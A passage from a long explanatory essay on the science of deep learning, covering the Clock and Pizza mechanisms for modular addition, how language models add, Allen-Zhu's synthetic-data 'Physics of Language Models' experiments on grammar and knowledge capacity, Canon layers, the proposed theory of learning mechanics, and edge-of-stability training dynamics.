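$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle, so confidence should be lower for some sums than others in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network.

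The team trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention that always weighted both numbers equally. In the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. When the researchers kept only one of that network's circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and none for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, as the Pizza formula implies. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

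The difference probably arises because a Clock has to multiply its inputs, which adjustable attention makes easy, while a Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple units can supply. As the team gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched rather sharply from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used no circles at all. So two networks can learn the same task from the same examples but use different internal methods.

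In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 5 is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 3, it must be 5. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors this way, but each unit still responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and units with other frequencies narrow down the group.

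McCracken and colleagues used their description to predict how many frequencies a network needs, which makes it less likely that the procedures look alike only because they are described vaguely. The number should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should only double it. They found this pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of moduli. The rule doesn't cover the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no trainable positions for the numbers, which learn nearly every frequency.

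Universality has been harder to establish for other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a generalized version of the Clock for operations such as combining permutations, and noted that Fourier transforms, the mathematics of frequencies, are specific to modular addition. McCracken and colleagues report that others later reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism. The details can vary even within modular addition. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found input weights that look more like square waves than cosines in networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric mechanism in a very different system that produces its answers as images.

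### Addition in language models

Circles also turn up in commercial language models, which are not trained on sums modulo 113. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent right. Each represented a number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding 47 and 38 on the circle that repeats every 10 means going 7/10 of the way round and then another 8/10, which ends at 5, the last digit of 85. The straight line gives the rough size.

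Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by changing the first number in a sum and then inserting their helix for the original number into the model's internal state. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points on average, compared with 8.3 for inserting the real internal state from the original sum and 3.1 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses to add. It did less well on other tasks, such as dividing by 5, where a general-purpose summary of the same size worked better.

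By contrast, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may overlap. A unit that responds whenever an answer ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but it could also be reading the circle of ten.

Two-digit sums are an easy case because each number was a single token in all three models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on longer numbers and found that all of them did badly as the numbers grew. In most mistakes, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong where two digits add up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake made up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying mistakes largely fit a simple empirical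 law, which was found without looking inside the models. Under this law, each borderline carry goes wrong independently with the same probability *p*, so a sum with *n* of them avoids such mistakes with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a mechanism for addition directly into the weights of two small language models, rather than looking for one that training had produced. The larger model had almost never got sums of 17 or more digits right. Afterwards, in all ten trials, the models added numbers of up to 30 digits without an error, though the agent had been able to test them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. Models given ordinary extra training on the same practice sums were less accurate on longer numbers. The experiment shows that such weights can hold an exact method, but not that training ever produces one.

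### Anatomy or physics?

Many of these results look like biology, because the researchers dissected particular networks and named the parts. One could object that this produces a catalogue of specimens and few general laws. Jamie Simon, a co-author of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, made a similar comparison in a 2026 interview with Imbue, a company that supports his research. He described mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning, a mostly qualitative science that picks apart anatomy and identifies circuits. He contrasted it with a "physics" that would start from the training process and use much more mathematics.

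The biological description has much in its favor. Nanda and colleagues admit that their analysis took much manual work and that their measures of progress apply to small networks on one task. The frequencies their network uses, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, are not special. The Clock and the Pizza are also rather like fish and whales, which both swim with their tails but move them in different directions.

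But "qualitative" is a poor description of the work on the Clock, in which five frequencies account for 95 per cent of the variation in more than a million output scores. Biology also has general laws, such as those of inheritance. It is more useful to distinguish results about one network from results about a class of networks. The threshold of 40 per cent, the theorem about cosines and the logarithmic rule all apply to classes of networks, and researchers derived them as well as checking or proving them. These results make the study of modular addition look more like physics, at least in method. But modular addition is an exceptionally simple task with a known answer, so it may give too hopeful an impression of what such derivations can achieve elsewhere.

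Simon replies that researchers need both levels. In the interview, he said it is very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares the theory of training to evolution in biology. An anatomist can describe an organ without knowing its history, but may not understand why it is there.

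In Pizza networks, Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle came with a second one, on which pairs that are nearly opposite on the first lie close together. The second circles could make up for the Pizza's weakness, but the finished network hardly used them. On their own they gave 16.7 per cent accuracy, against 99.7 per cent for the main circles. The researchers conjecture that the second circles were useful early in training and that weight decay later made them nearly idle. If so, only the history of training explains why they are there.

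Influence also runs in the other direction. Nanda had described the trigonometric mechanism in a blog post, which Gromov cites, before Gromov derived his cosines. A theory of averages may not help someone who wants to know why a model gets one particular carry wrong, because that person has to find the units responsible.

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, interpretability researchers have recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory science, and a pragmatic one, which mainly wants to intervene in particular cases. The pragmatic camp might be closer to medicine than to biology or physics. Simon told Imbue that there is no more reason in principle to expect a physics of deep learning than "a pharmacology of deep learning", and that he speaks of physics only because his questions keep leading to something that resembles it.

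## Language models trained on artificial data: do simplified worlds reveal general laws?

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" It may have learned the answer from a biography, or the same question may have been in its training data, perhaps in another language. Researchers can rarely tell which, because they would have to search trillions of words for every possible rewording. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who did this work at Meta's research lab FAIR, avoids the problem by training language models on text he made up. His tasks are closer to ordinary language than modular addition is, but he still knows every rule and fact behind them. He and his collaborators call this work "Physics of Language Models".

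ICML's *Physics of Language Models*, the abstract of a 2024 conference tutorial, outlines the approach:

1. Divide "intelligence" into parts, such as grammar, reasoning and knowledge, and choose one.
2. Write a program that generates text exercising that part.
3. Train models on the text from scratch, and vary one factor at a time, such as the wording or the size of the model.
4. Probe the trained models to see how they store and process information.

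The stated aim is to find "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models), rather than facts about one version of GPT or Llama.

### LEGO's shortcut

The LEGO task, which Bubeck used to illustrate controlled experiments, was a forerunner. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) gave networks scrambled chains such as *a* = +1; *b* = −*a*; *e* = +*b*; *d* = −*f*; *c* = +*d*; *f* = +*e*, and asked for the value of every letter. Following the chain shows that *a* is 1, then *b*, *e* and *f* are −1, and finally *d* and *c* are 1. Counting the minus signs also gives the last value, since there are two and they cancel, making *c* equal to 1.

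Some networks seemed to take a shortcut, jumping to the end of the chain and filling in the rest from both ends. This worked on chains of the usual length but not on longer ones, so a good score on familiar problems didn't show that a network had learned to reason step by step. In one test, the networks saw chains of twelve letters but were trained on the answers for only the first six. BERT, a standard transformer, did only slightly better than guessing on the seventh letter. ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly, got the seventh and eighth almost entirely right.

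The team also studied why networks trained first on ordinary text did better at LEGO. They found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which tokens to read, connected identical letters across the input. Their evidence suggests that the earlier training helped because it had already produced such heads. If so, it supplied a better starting point rather than any knowledge about equations. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) used LEGO to study how transformers reuse familiar structure.

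### Trees inside the network

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for expanding symbols into other symbols until only words are left. In English, for example, a sentence can expand into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the noun phrase can expand into "the" and a noun. As *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, such rules give every sentence a hidden tree, with the words as its leaves and the intermediate symbols above them.

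*Physics of Language Models*, Part 1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses invented grammars whose only words are 1, 2 and 3. In one of them, the symbol 7 can become 2 2 1, the symbol 8 can become 1 2 or 3 3 1, and the symbol 9 can become 3 3. The words 3 3 1 2 might therefore be a 9 followed by an 8, or an 8 followed by the start of a 7. A reader can't tell which without looking much further along, and a sentence can have up to 729 words. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the hardest grammar allows more than 10<sup>80</sup> sentences, out of more than 10<sup>140</sup> possible strings of similar length, so a random guess would almost never be valid.

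They trained networks of the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the sentences but not the trees. The better versions usually completed sentences correctly. Their output was also about as varied as the grammar itself, so they had not just memorized a small stock of sentences. For the hardest grammar, one version's sentences had an entropy of 272 bits, against 268 for the grammar's own.

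To find out whether the network had learned the trees, the two researchers used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up numbers from inside the network, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Because a probe can do so little by itself, anything it reads off easily must already be laid out plainly in the network. The probes recovered the tree symbols almost perfectly, and the journal version, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), repeats this result.

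The attention patterns also resembled dynamic programming, a textbook method of parsing that first finds short units and then joins neighbouring ones into longer units. In the network, a word at the end of one unit tended to attend to the ends of nearby units, even when they were hundreds of words back. A parser would need the same information to join the units.

The evidence that the network parses this way is weaker than the evidence for the circles in modular addition. A probe shows that information is present, but researchers have to remove or change that information to show that the network depends on it. Allen-Zhu and Li also chose grammars with a neat layered structure to get clean results, and they don't claim to have covered all grammars. English grammar is far easier. A grammar from a standard collection of parsed English gives sentences of about 28 words, and a network with only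 100,000 parameters can learn it. So the experiment shows that transformers can learn deep structure without help, but not that commercial models treat English the same way.

### Memorized but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, with about 50 possible wordings for each sentence. They trained a network with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, then trained it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

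The network had memorized the biographies. Given the text up to a fact, it predicted the first token of that fact more than 99 per cent of the time. But it could hardly answer any questions about the people in the test unless it had read about them in several versions:

| What the network read about each person | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
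| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Making the network more than five times as large and training it for 1,350 passes over the biographies did not help if it had read only one version of each.

Probes suggested why. When a network trained on one biography per person had processed only the name, a probe identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing the most common employer. The probe became almost perfect only just before the employer's name appeared in the text. The network had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who went to that university works at Meta", which doesn't help with a question that gives only the name. In the network trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could find all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

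This is a good example of the physics-style method. Only the wording changed, the effect was very large, and the probes found a mechanism that also fits the intermediate cases. The work also led to the practical suggestion of having a small model rewrite important training text in several ways. Another option is to mix the practice questions into training from the start, which gave 86.6 per cent even with single biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group later confirmed their results in Llama-7B, a model trained on real text.

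### Two bits per parameter

The invented biographies also make it possible to measure how much a model knows. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, so choosing one of 200 equally likely cities takes log<sub>2</sub> 200, or 7.6 bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns. (The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds nothing.) Each person's facts therefore amount to

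$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

Partial knowledge also counts. If a model gives the right city a probability of one half, it is one bit short and is counted as storing 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on artificial biographies of up to 10 million people. A model that learned everything about 10 million people would store 516 million bits, including four bits per name because they use 10 million of 160 million possible names. After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, learning all 10 million biographies should take about 258 million parameters.

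The researchers apply this to a model with 7 billion parameters, which should be able to store 14 billion bits, equivalent to the facts about some 290 million of their invented people. They think this is also more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together, but that claim rests on a guess. They estimate that those sources have 20.5 billion words, so the claim holds only if the average word contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge, which nobody has measured.

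The 7-billion-parameter model is also 14 times larger than the largest for which they report the two-bit result, and its capacity depends a great deal on the training text. Their other measurements, scaled up in the same way, give:

| Times each fact appears | Other text | Bits per parameter | A model with 7 billion parameters stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| 100 | None | 1 | 7 billion bits |
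| 100 | Seven tokens of junk for each useful one | 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits |
| 100 | The same junk, but with a label on the useful text | 0.5 | 3.5 billion bits |

The label can be just the website's name at the start of each page. The network learns by itself which labels mark pages with facts worth storing.

### Is two a constant of nature?

The two researchers call the figure of two bits "a relatively universal law" among common designs of language model, with some justification. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the capacity was nearly the same in three families of models, in deep and shallow networks, and even in networks without the layers that many researchers had thought stored most facts. Rounding each parameter to 8 binary digits made no difference, though rounding to 4 reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits. But after only 100 appearances, Llama-style models stored about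 a quarter less than GPT-2-style ones. The figure of two bits therefore applies to facts that appear about 1,000 times in training, and most facts on the internet probably don't appear that often.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a different figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no facts or patterns, and measured how many fewer bits someone would need to record the sequences if they had the model. For example, recording 100 coin tosses takes 100 bits. If a model gives each actual result a probability of 0.9, someone who has the model needs only about 15 bits, so the model has memorized the other 85. A model's capacity is the largest number of bits it memorizes as the amount of random data increases.

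By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter model can hold 25 billion bits instead of 14 billion. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about its data, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts. A network trained on biographies also has to learn English words and sentence patterns, which takes up some of its parameters without adding to Allen-Zhu and Li's count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of commercial models whose makers don't publish it, describes 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier 2. That is misleading because the two figures measure different things.

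The figure can also change when the definition stays the same, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of small transformers and found 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Even among the models that Morris and colleagues trained at half precision, the values ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. In all three studies, however, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The proportionality therefore looks fairly general, but the constant varies from case to case, as resistance does in Ohm's law.

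Knowing a model's capacity still helps explain other behavior. On random data, Morris and colleagues found that the rise and fall of errors known as double descent occurred just when the data exceeded the model's capacity. On real text, models also began to rely less on memorized details and more on general patterns at about that point. By their estimate, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. That is about one five-hundredth of a bit for each of the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on, so it can't have memorized more than a small part of them.

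### A prediction tested on real text

None of these capacity measurements tests whether a discovery made with artificial data improves an ordinary language model. Canon layers are a better test. In the grammar experiments, networks that simply averaged earlier tokens had done surprisingly well, which suggested that transformers lack an easy way to pass information between neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, added one. If *h*<sub>t</sub> is the list of numbers that represents token *t* inside the network, a Canon layer replaces it with

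$$h'_t = h_t + w_0 h_t + w_1 h_{t-1} + w_2 h_{t-2} + w_3 h_{t-3}$$

The weights *w* are learned separately for each position in the list. The layers are named after the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a fixed delay. They add at most 0.15 per cent to a transformer's parameters.

Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers on five artificial tasks. In one, the network receives a shuffled list of which item follows which, and must identify the item several steps after a given one without writing out the steps in between. Canon layers at least doubled the number of steps transformers could follow. He then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, a typical scale for university research, and most of the gains were indistinguishable from noise. Changing only the random numbers at the start of training could shift test scores by 2 to 4 points.

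Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, repeated the comparison with at least ten times as much text and models of up to 8 billion parameters. There were 64 training runs, and each of the largest cost roughly $100,000. Many of them used linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. The main predictions fared as follows:

| Finding on artificial tasks | Real text, 100 billion tokens | Real text, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
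|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in all eight matched comparisons |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Differences within the noise | Average scores within 0.3 points |
| Linear models are worse at finding facts in a text | Some evidence | Clear evidence |
| Linear models are slower to learn questions that need several steps | All models fail | Nearly all models close to guessing |

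At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers scored 62.4 per cent on the 57-subject test used on Chinchilla, against 60.6 per cent without them. It reached the ordinary transformer's final score with about 28 per cent less training text. To test how well models find facts, Allen-Zhu scattered five birth years among 500 tokens of unrelated text. Transformers almost always found the right one. The linear models found it between 72 and 98 per cent of the time, although they did as well as the transformers or better on standard tests.

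The most awkward result is in the last row of the table. Each model read the birth years of three people and three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. It then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50 per cent, and they lost most of this advantage when unrelated text was put in between. These were modest models without any further training in answering questions, so the result doesn't apply to today's leading systems. In the artificial world, Canon layers had helped most with reasoning over several steps. The large runs couldn't confirm this because the models barely learned to reason over two steps.

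At least one of the earlier claims failed. Allen-Zhu had written in the 2025 paper that Canon layers never hurt performance, but in the later runs the layers lowered the score of one small linear model, Mamba2, from 45.4 to 43.1 per cent on the 57-subject test. He calls this a genuine regression. He is also the only author of both papers, and he improved two of the linear designs before comparing them. His recipes, code and results are public, so others can check the work, but repeating it in full would take over a million hours of processor time.

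### A spherical cow in a vacuum

A critic could object that these experiments simplify too much. Real text combines grammar, facts, jokes and mistakes, so an ability that looks separate in a model trained on artificial data may depend on all the others in a model trained on real text.

Allen-Zhu compares his tasks to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, which reveal basic principles by removing everything that obscures them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a frictionless plane is useful largely because physicists know how to put the friction back. They can add drag to their equation for a falling ball and predict how it falls through air. No one has an equation that predicts how the results of Allen-Zhu's tasks would change if the models were also trained on the rest of the internet. Such additions can have large effects. When Allen-Zhu and Li added junk text to their biographies,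 the amount of useful knowledge that a model stored fell by a factor of 20. Still, they discovered this by adding one complication and measuring the result, and the same method could be used for others.

Believers in scale object that effects in small models fade as models grow. Allen-Zhu answers that several patterns he found in small models reappeared in his large training runs, where the models were about 80 times larger. He also argues that when two designs score the same on real text, the experiment is often just too crude to tell them apart. He was right about Canon layers for transformers, since a more sensitive experiment did reveal the gain. But as a general defence, this argument would let no result count against the artificial tasks, because agreement with real training would support them and disagreement would show only that the real training was too crude. To avoid this, he would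 need to estimate in advance how large an experiment must be to show the effect.

In Liu's *What's the difference*, an effect can grow with scale, shrink or change form, and the Canon results so far don't fit neatly into any one of these possibilities. For transformers trained on a trillion tokens, the saving in text didn't change much, at 25 per cent for 1.3 billion parameters, 32 per cent for 3 billion and 28 per cent for 8 billion. For the simplest linear model, it fell from 62 to 40 to 24 per cent, as the sceptics would expect. A change of form might explain why the same layers improve multi-step reasoning in the artificial world but mostly improve ordinary test scores in the real one.

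The claim that an effect has changed form in a large model is easy to make, because a large model does so many things that one of them will usually resemble the effect seen in the small model. Testing the claim would require identifying the cause in the small model, changing it in the large one, and checking that the supposed new form of the effect changes as predicted. This should be possible for the biographies. A company could add invented people to the training text of a very large model, some described once and others in five different ways, and then ask the model questions about them. If it answered equally well about both groups, the effect would have vanished with scale.

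The test still needed for Canon layers is to include simple two-step questions in the training text of large models from an early stage, which Allen-Zhu already recommends for practical reasons. His artificial tasks imply that transformers should then learn to answer such questions sooner than linear models, and that Canon layers should help. If the linear models learned just as quickly, it would be hard to attribute that result to a crude experiment, because the models would be learning the skill in question.

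Universities can't afford to train the largest models, so Liu wants companies to publish theirs, or at least the phenomena they observe in them. He adds that academics must first find interesting things to measure in small models, so the companies know what to look for.

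## Learning mechanics: a proposed theory of how networks train

A general theory of training might let researchers calculate how a result from one of Allen-Zhu's artificial worlds would change in a full-sized training run. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that theorists have begun to build such a theory, which they call learning mechanics.

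The paper grew out of a week in a cabin in the Berkshires, where researchers who had mostly just finished their doctorates exchanged ideas. Simon told Imbue that the paper's five lines of evidence began as advice for newcomers, such as "look for toy models". Kunin said the paper left out other approaches to the subject. Its writers are arguing for a research programme they work on, and some of the successes they cite are their own.

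### Five lines of evidence

One of the five lines is simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, and another is simple laws found by measurement, such as scaling laws. The other three concern limits, hyperparameters and universality.

Taking a limit means letting some number grow without bound or shrink to zero. In the expression 5 + 1/*x*, the second term vanishes as *x* grows, and 5 is already a very good approximation when *x* is 10,000. Simon gives 10,000 as a typical width for a large language model, so theorists hope that infinitely wide networks resemble real ones. They have found two kinds, which differ in how strongly the designer shrinks the network's output as the width grows:

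- If the last layer's weights shrink with the square root of the width, each parameter hardly moves during training, although all the tiny movements together change the output a great deal. Theorists can solve this "lazy" network, but it never learns new features.
- If those weights shrink with the width itself, the parameters have to move further to have the same effect, and the network does learn features. This "rich" network is more realistic and much harder to solve.

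The fourteen researchers suspect that every practical network approximates an infinite ideal, much as the grid in a weather forecast approximates continuous air. They call this the discretization hypothesis and admit that nobody has made it precise. They say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that engineers couldn't get any other way.

The work on hyperparameters has been the most useful in practice. Hyperparameters are the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the width. The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one, and trying several on the largest models takes too much compute. The theory of the rich limit gives a rule for rescaling the learning rate and the starting parameters as the width grows. In experiments on transformers that used this rule, the best learning rate for a narrow network was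 close to the best for a wide one. The theory covers only infinite width, so it doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at the widths engineers use.

As evidence of universality, the paper describes image generators with different designs that turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. It also reports that the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. This second claim is shaky, since 2026 work that the paper itself cites found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity. The same difficulty arises with the Clock and the Pizza, which count as one method or two depending on how closely one looks.

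### What the fourteen want from a mechanics

Mechanics is the branch of physics that studies how forces move things. Training can be described the same way if one treats a network's parameters as its position, as Ganguli does. The gradient then acts as a force that pushes the network toward lower loss. The paper extends the comparison to methods, since physicists also rely on solvable cases, limits and averages over many parts. The name is therefore based on a similarity in methods and mathematics, not on the idea that parameters are a kind of matter.

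The likeness is imperfect. In Newton's mechanics a force sets the acceleration, so a planet keeps moving even when nothing pushes it. In plain gradient descent, the gradient sets the step itself, and the network stops wherever the loss is flat. It moves less like a planet than like Einstein's grain in water, which drifts at a speed proportional to the force on it. (Engineers often add a momentum term, which lets the network coast a little.)

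Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out further differences. The loss isn't strictly a physical energy, because it depends on the data and can change when engineers change the training procedure. Most training uses a small random batch of examples for each step, which makes the steps noisy. This noise is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the network's current weights, so a network in training need not follow Boltzmann's formula for a system in equilibrium. A physicist can still borrow the mathematics, but has to check whether each borrowed result assumes equilibrium.

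The fourteen authors want the theory to start from the training rule, to be mathematical, and to predict measurements that are easy to repeat. It should describe the training process, the internal representations and the final parameters together, yet be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful, for example by removing much of the trial and error in choosing hyperparameters. They want it to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it fails.

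Proponents of learning mechanics expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. This needn't be a serious defect, since Newton's mechanics also fails near the speed of light, but it is awkward for a field that takes so much of its evidence from such networks, including those that add modulo 113. Theorists would have to say which networks the theory covers before an experiment contradicts it. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by saying the theory didn't apply to that network.

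### When a step is too long

The best case for learning mechanics is the edge of stability, the instability that Bubeck's team found helpful in a toy model. It concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most steeply. (In mathematical terms, this is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives.)

Consider a valley with its lowest point at *x* = 0 and a loss of ½λ*x*², where λ is the curvature. The slope at *x* is λ*x*, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η has the effect

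$$x \;\to\; x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

Each step multiplies *x* by the same factor. If the factor lies between −1 and 1, *x* shrinks towards the bottom of the valley. If ηλ is greater than 2, the factor is below −1, so *x* changes sign at every step and grows. The boundary is therefore at λ = 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lies at 20, and a small difference in curvature on either side of it has a large effect:

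| Steps taken | *x* when λ = 19 | *x* when λ = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

The same rule explains why the one-parameter network with the answer *w* = 3 stopped converging at a learning rate of 0.25. Its loss has a curvature of 8, and 2/8 is 0.25.

A real network has many directions, each with its own curvature, and one direction beyond the boundary is enough to make training unstable. Theorists had therefore usually assumed that successful training keeps the sharpness below 2/η.

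### What the experiments found

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) showed that this assumption is wrong. The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. When it reached 2/η, it stopped rising and hovered at or just above that value.

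In one run, they trained a small network to classify photographs with a learning rate of 0.01, so the boundary was at 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the parameters swung back and forth along the steepest direction by growing amounts, as the formula predicts. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then came down again and kept falling over the long run, with many small rises on the way, even though the formula implies that the swings would keep growing without limit.

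To check whether the learning rate had stopped the sharpness at 200, or whether this loss simply could not get any sharper, the team trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new boundary of 300. One common form of momentum, with strength β, moves the boundary to (2 + 2β)/η, so a momentum of 0.9 would raise it from 200 to 380. In the team's experiments with momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the boundary given by this formula.

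The pattern held for eleven small image networks, each trained with two kinds of loss, and for larger image networks and a transformer trained on text. But with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training, and networks sharpen less when they are very wide or the task is easy.

Engineers could avoid the edge by using tiny steps, but training would then take many more of them. When the team trained a standard image network with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. To stay below the boundary throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 2/2,228, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

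### Why training doesn't blow up

The team had no explanation for the recovery. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found one by going a step beyond the usual approximation, which treats the valley as having the same curvature everywhere. In fact, the curvature *S* changes as the network moves along the valley floor. If *x* is the distance from the floor, the loss is roughly

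$$L_{\text{floor}} + \tfrac{1}{2} S x^2$$

When *x* is tiny, the second term hardly matters, and training lowers the first. This usually leads into a narrower part of the valley, where *S* is larger. When the swings are wide, the second term becomes important, and lowering it pushes the network towards a wider part of the valley, where *S* is smaller.

Let *y* be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and his co-authors reduced the process to two rules:

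$$x \to -(1 + \eta y)\,x, \qquad y \to y + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x^2\right)$$

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β how strongly the swings lower it. Suppose that η is 0.1, α is 1 and β is 50. The process then goes through four stages:

1. While the swings are small, the sharpness rises. At *x* = 0.1, it rises by 0.075 per step.
2. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, *y* is positive and the swings grow.
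3. When they grow wider than 0.2, the term in brackets turns negative and the sharpness starts to fall. At *x* = 0.4, it falls by 0.3 per step.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again.

Damian and colleagues compare this to predators and prey, whose numbers keep each other in check. As a result, gradient descent behaves almost as if it were minimizing the loss under the constraint that the sharpness not exceed 2/η. Their proof of this assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable at a time. They also repeated the 2021 experiments and reported that their equations described the results well.

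### Predicting the whole path

Following every swing is hard, and for most purposes nobody needs to. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict only the average path, as one might describe a car's route without mentioning every small movement of the steering wheel. With one unstable direction, their idea leads to the equation

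$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S$$

Here *w* stands for all the parameters, and ∇*L* and ∇*S* are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness. While the network is at the edge, the average squared swing, σ², must have the value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. The rules above give σ² = 2α/β, so no one has to fit it to the results.

The team calculated such paths for several practical network designs and compared them with real training. They report that the smoothed loss curves matched closely over long runs. Without the last term, the equation describes training in infinitely small steps, and the predicted path becomes inaccurate once the network reaches the edge. The theory also explains how training can progress even though the loss goes up and down. The measured loss is the loss on the average path, which falls steadily, plus an extra amount caused by the swings.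 The same approach worked for RMSProp, a method related to Adam, which engineers commonly use.

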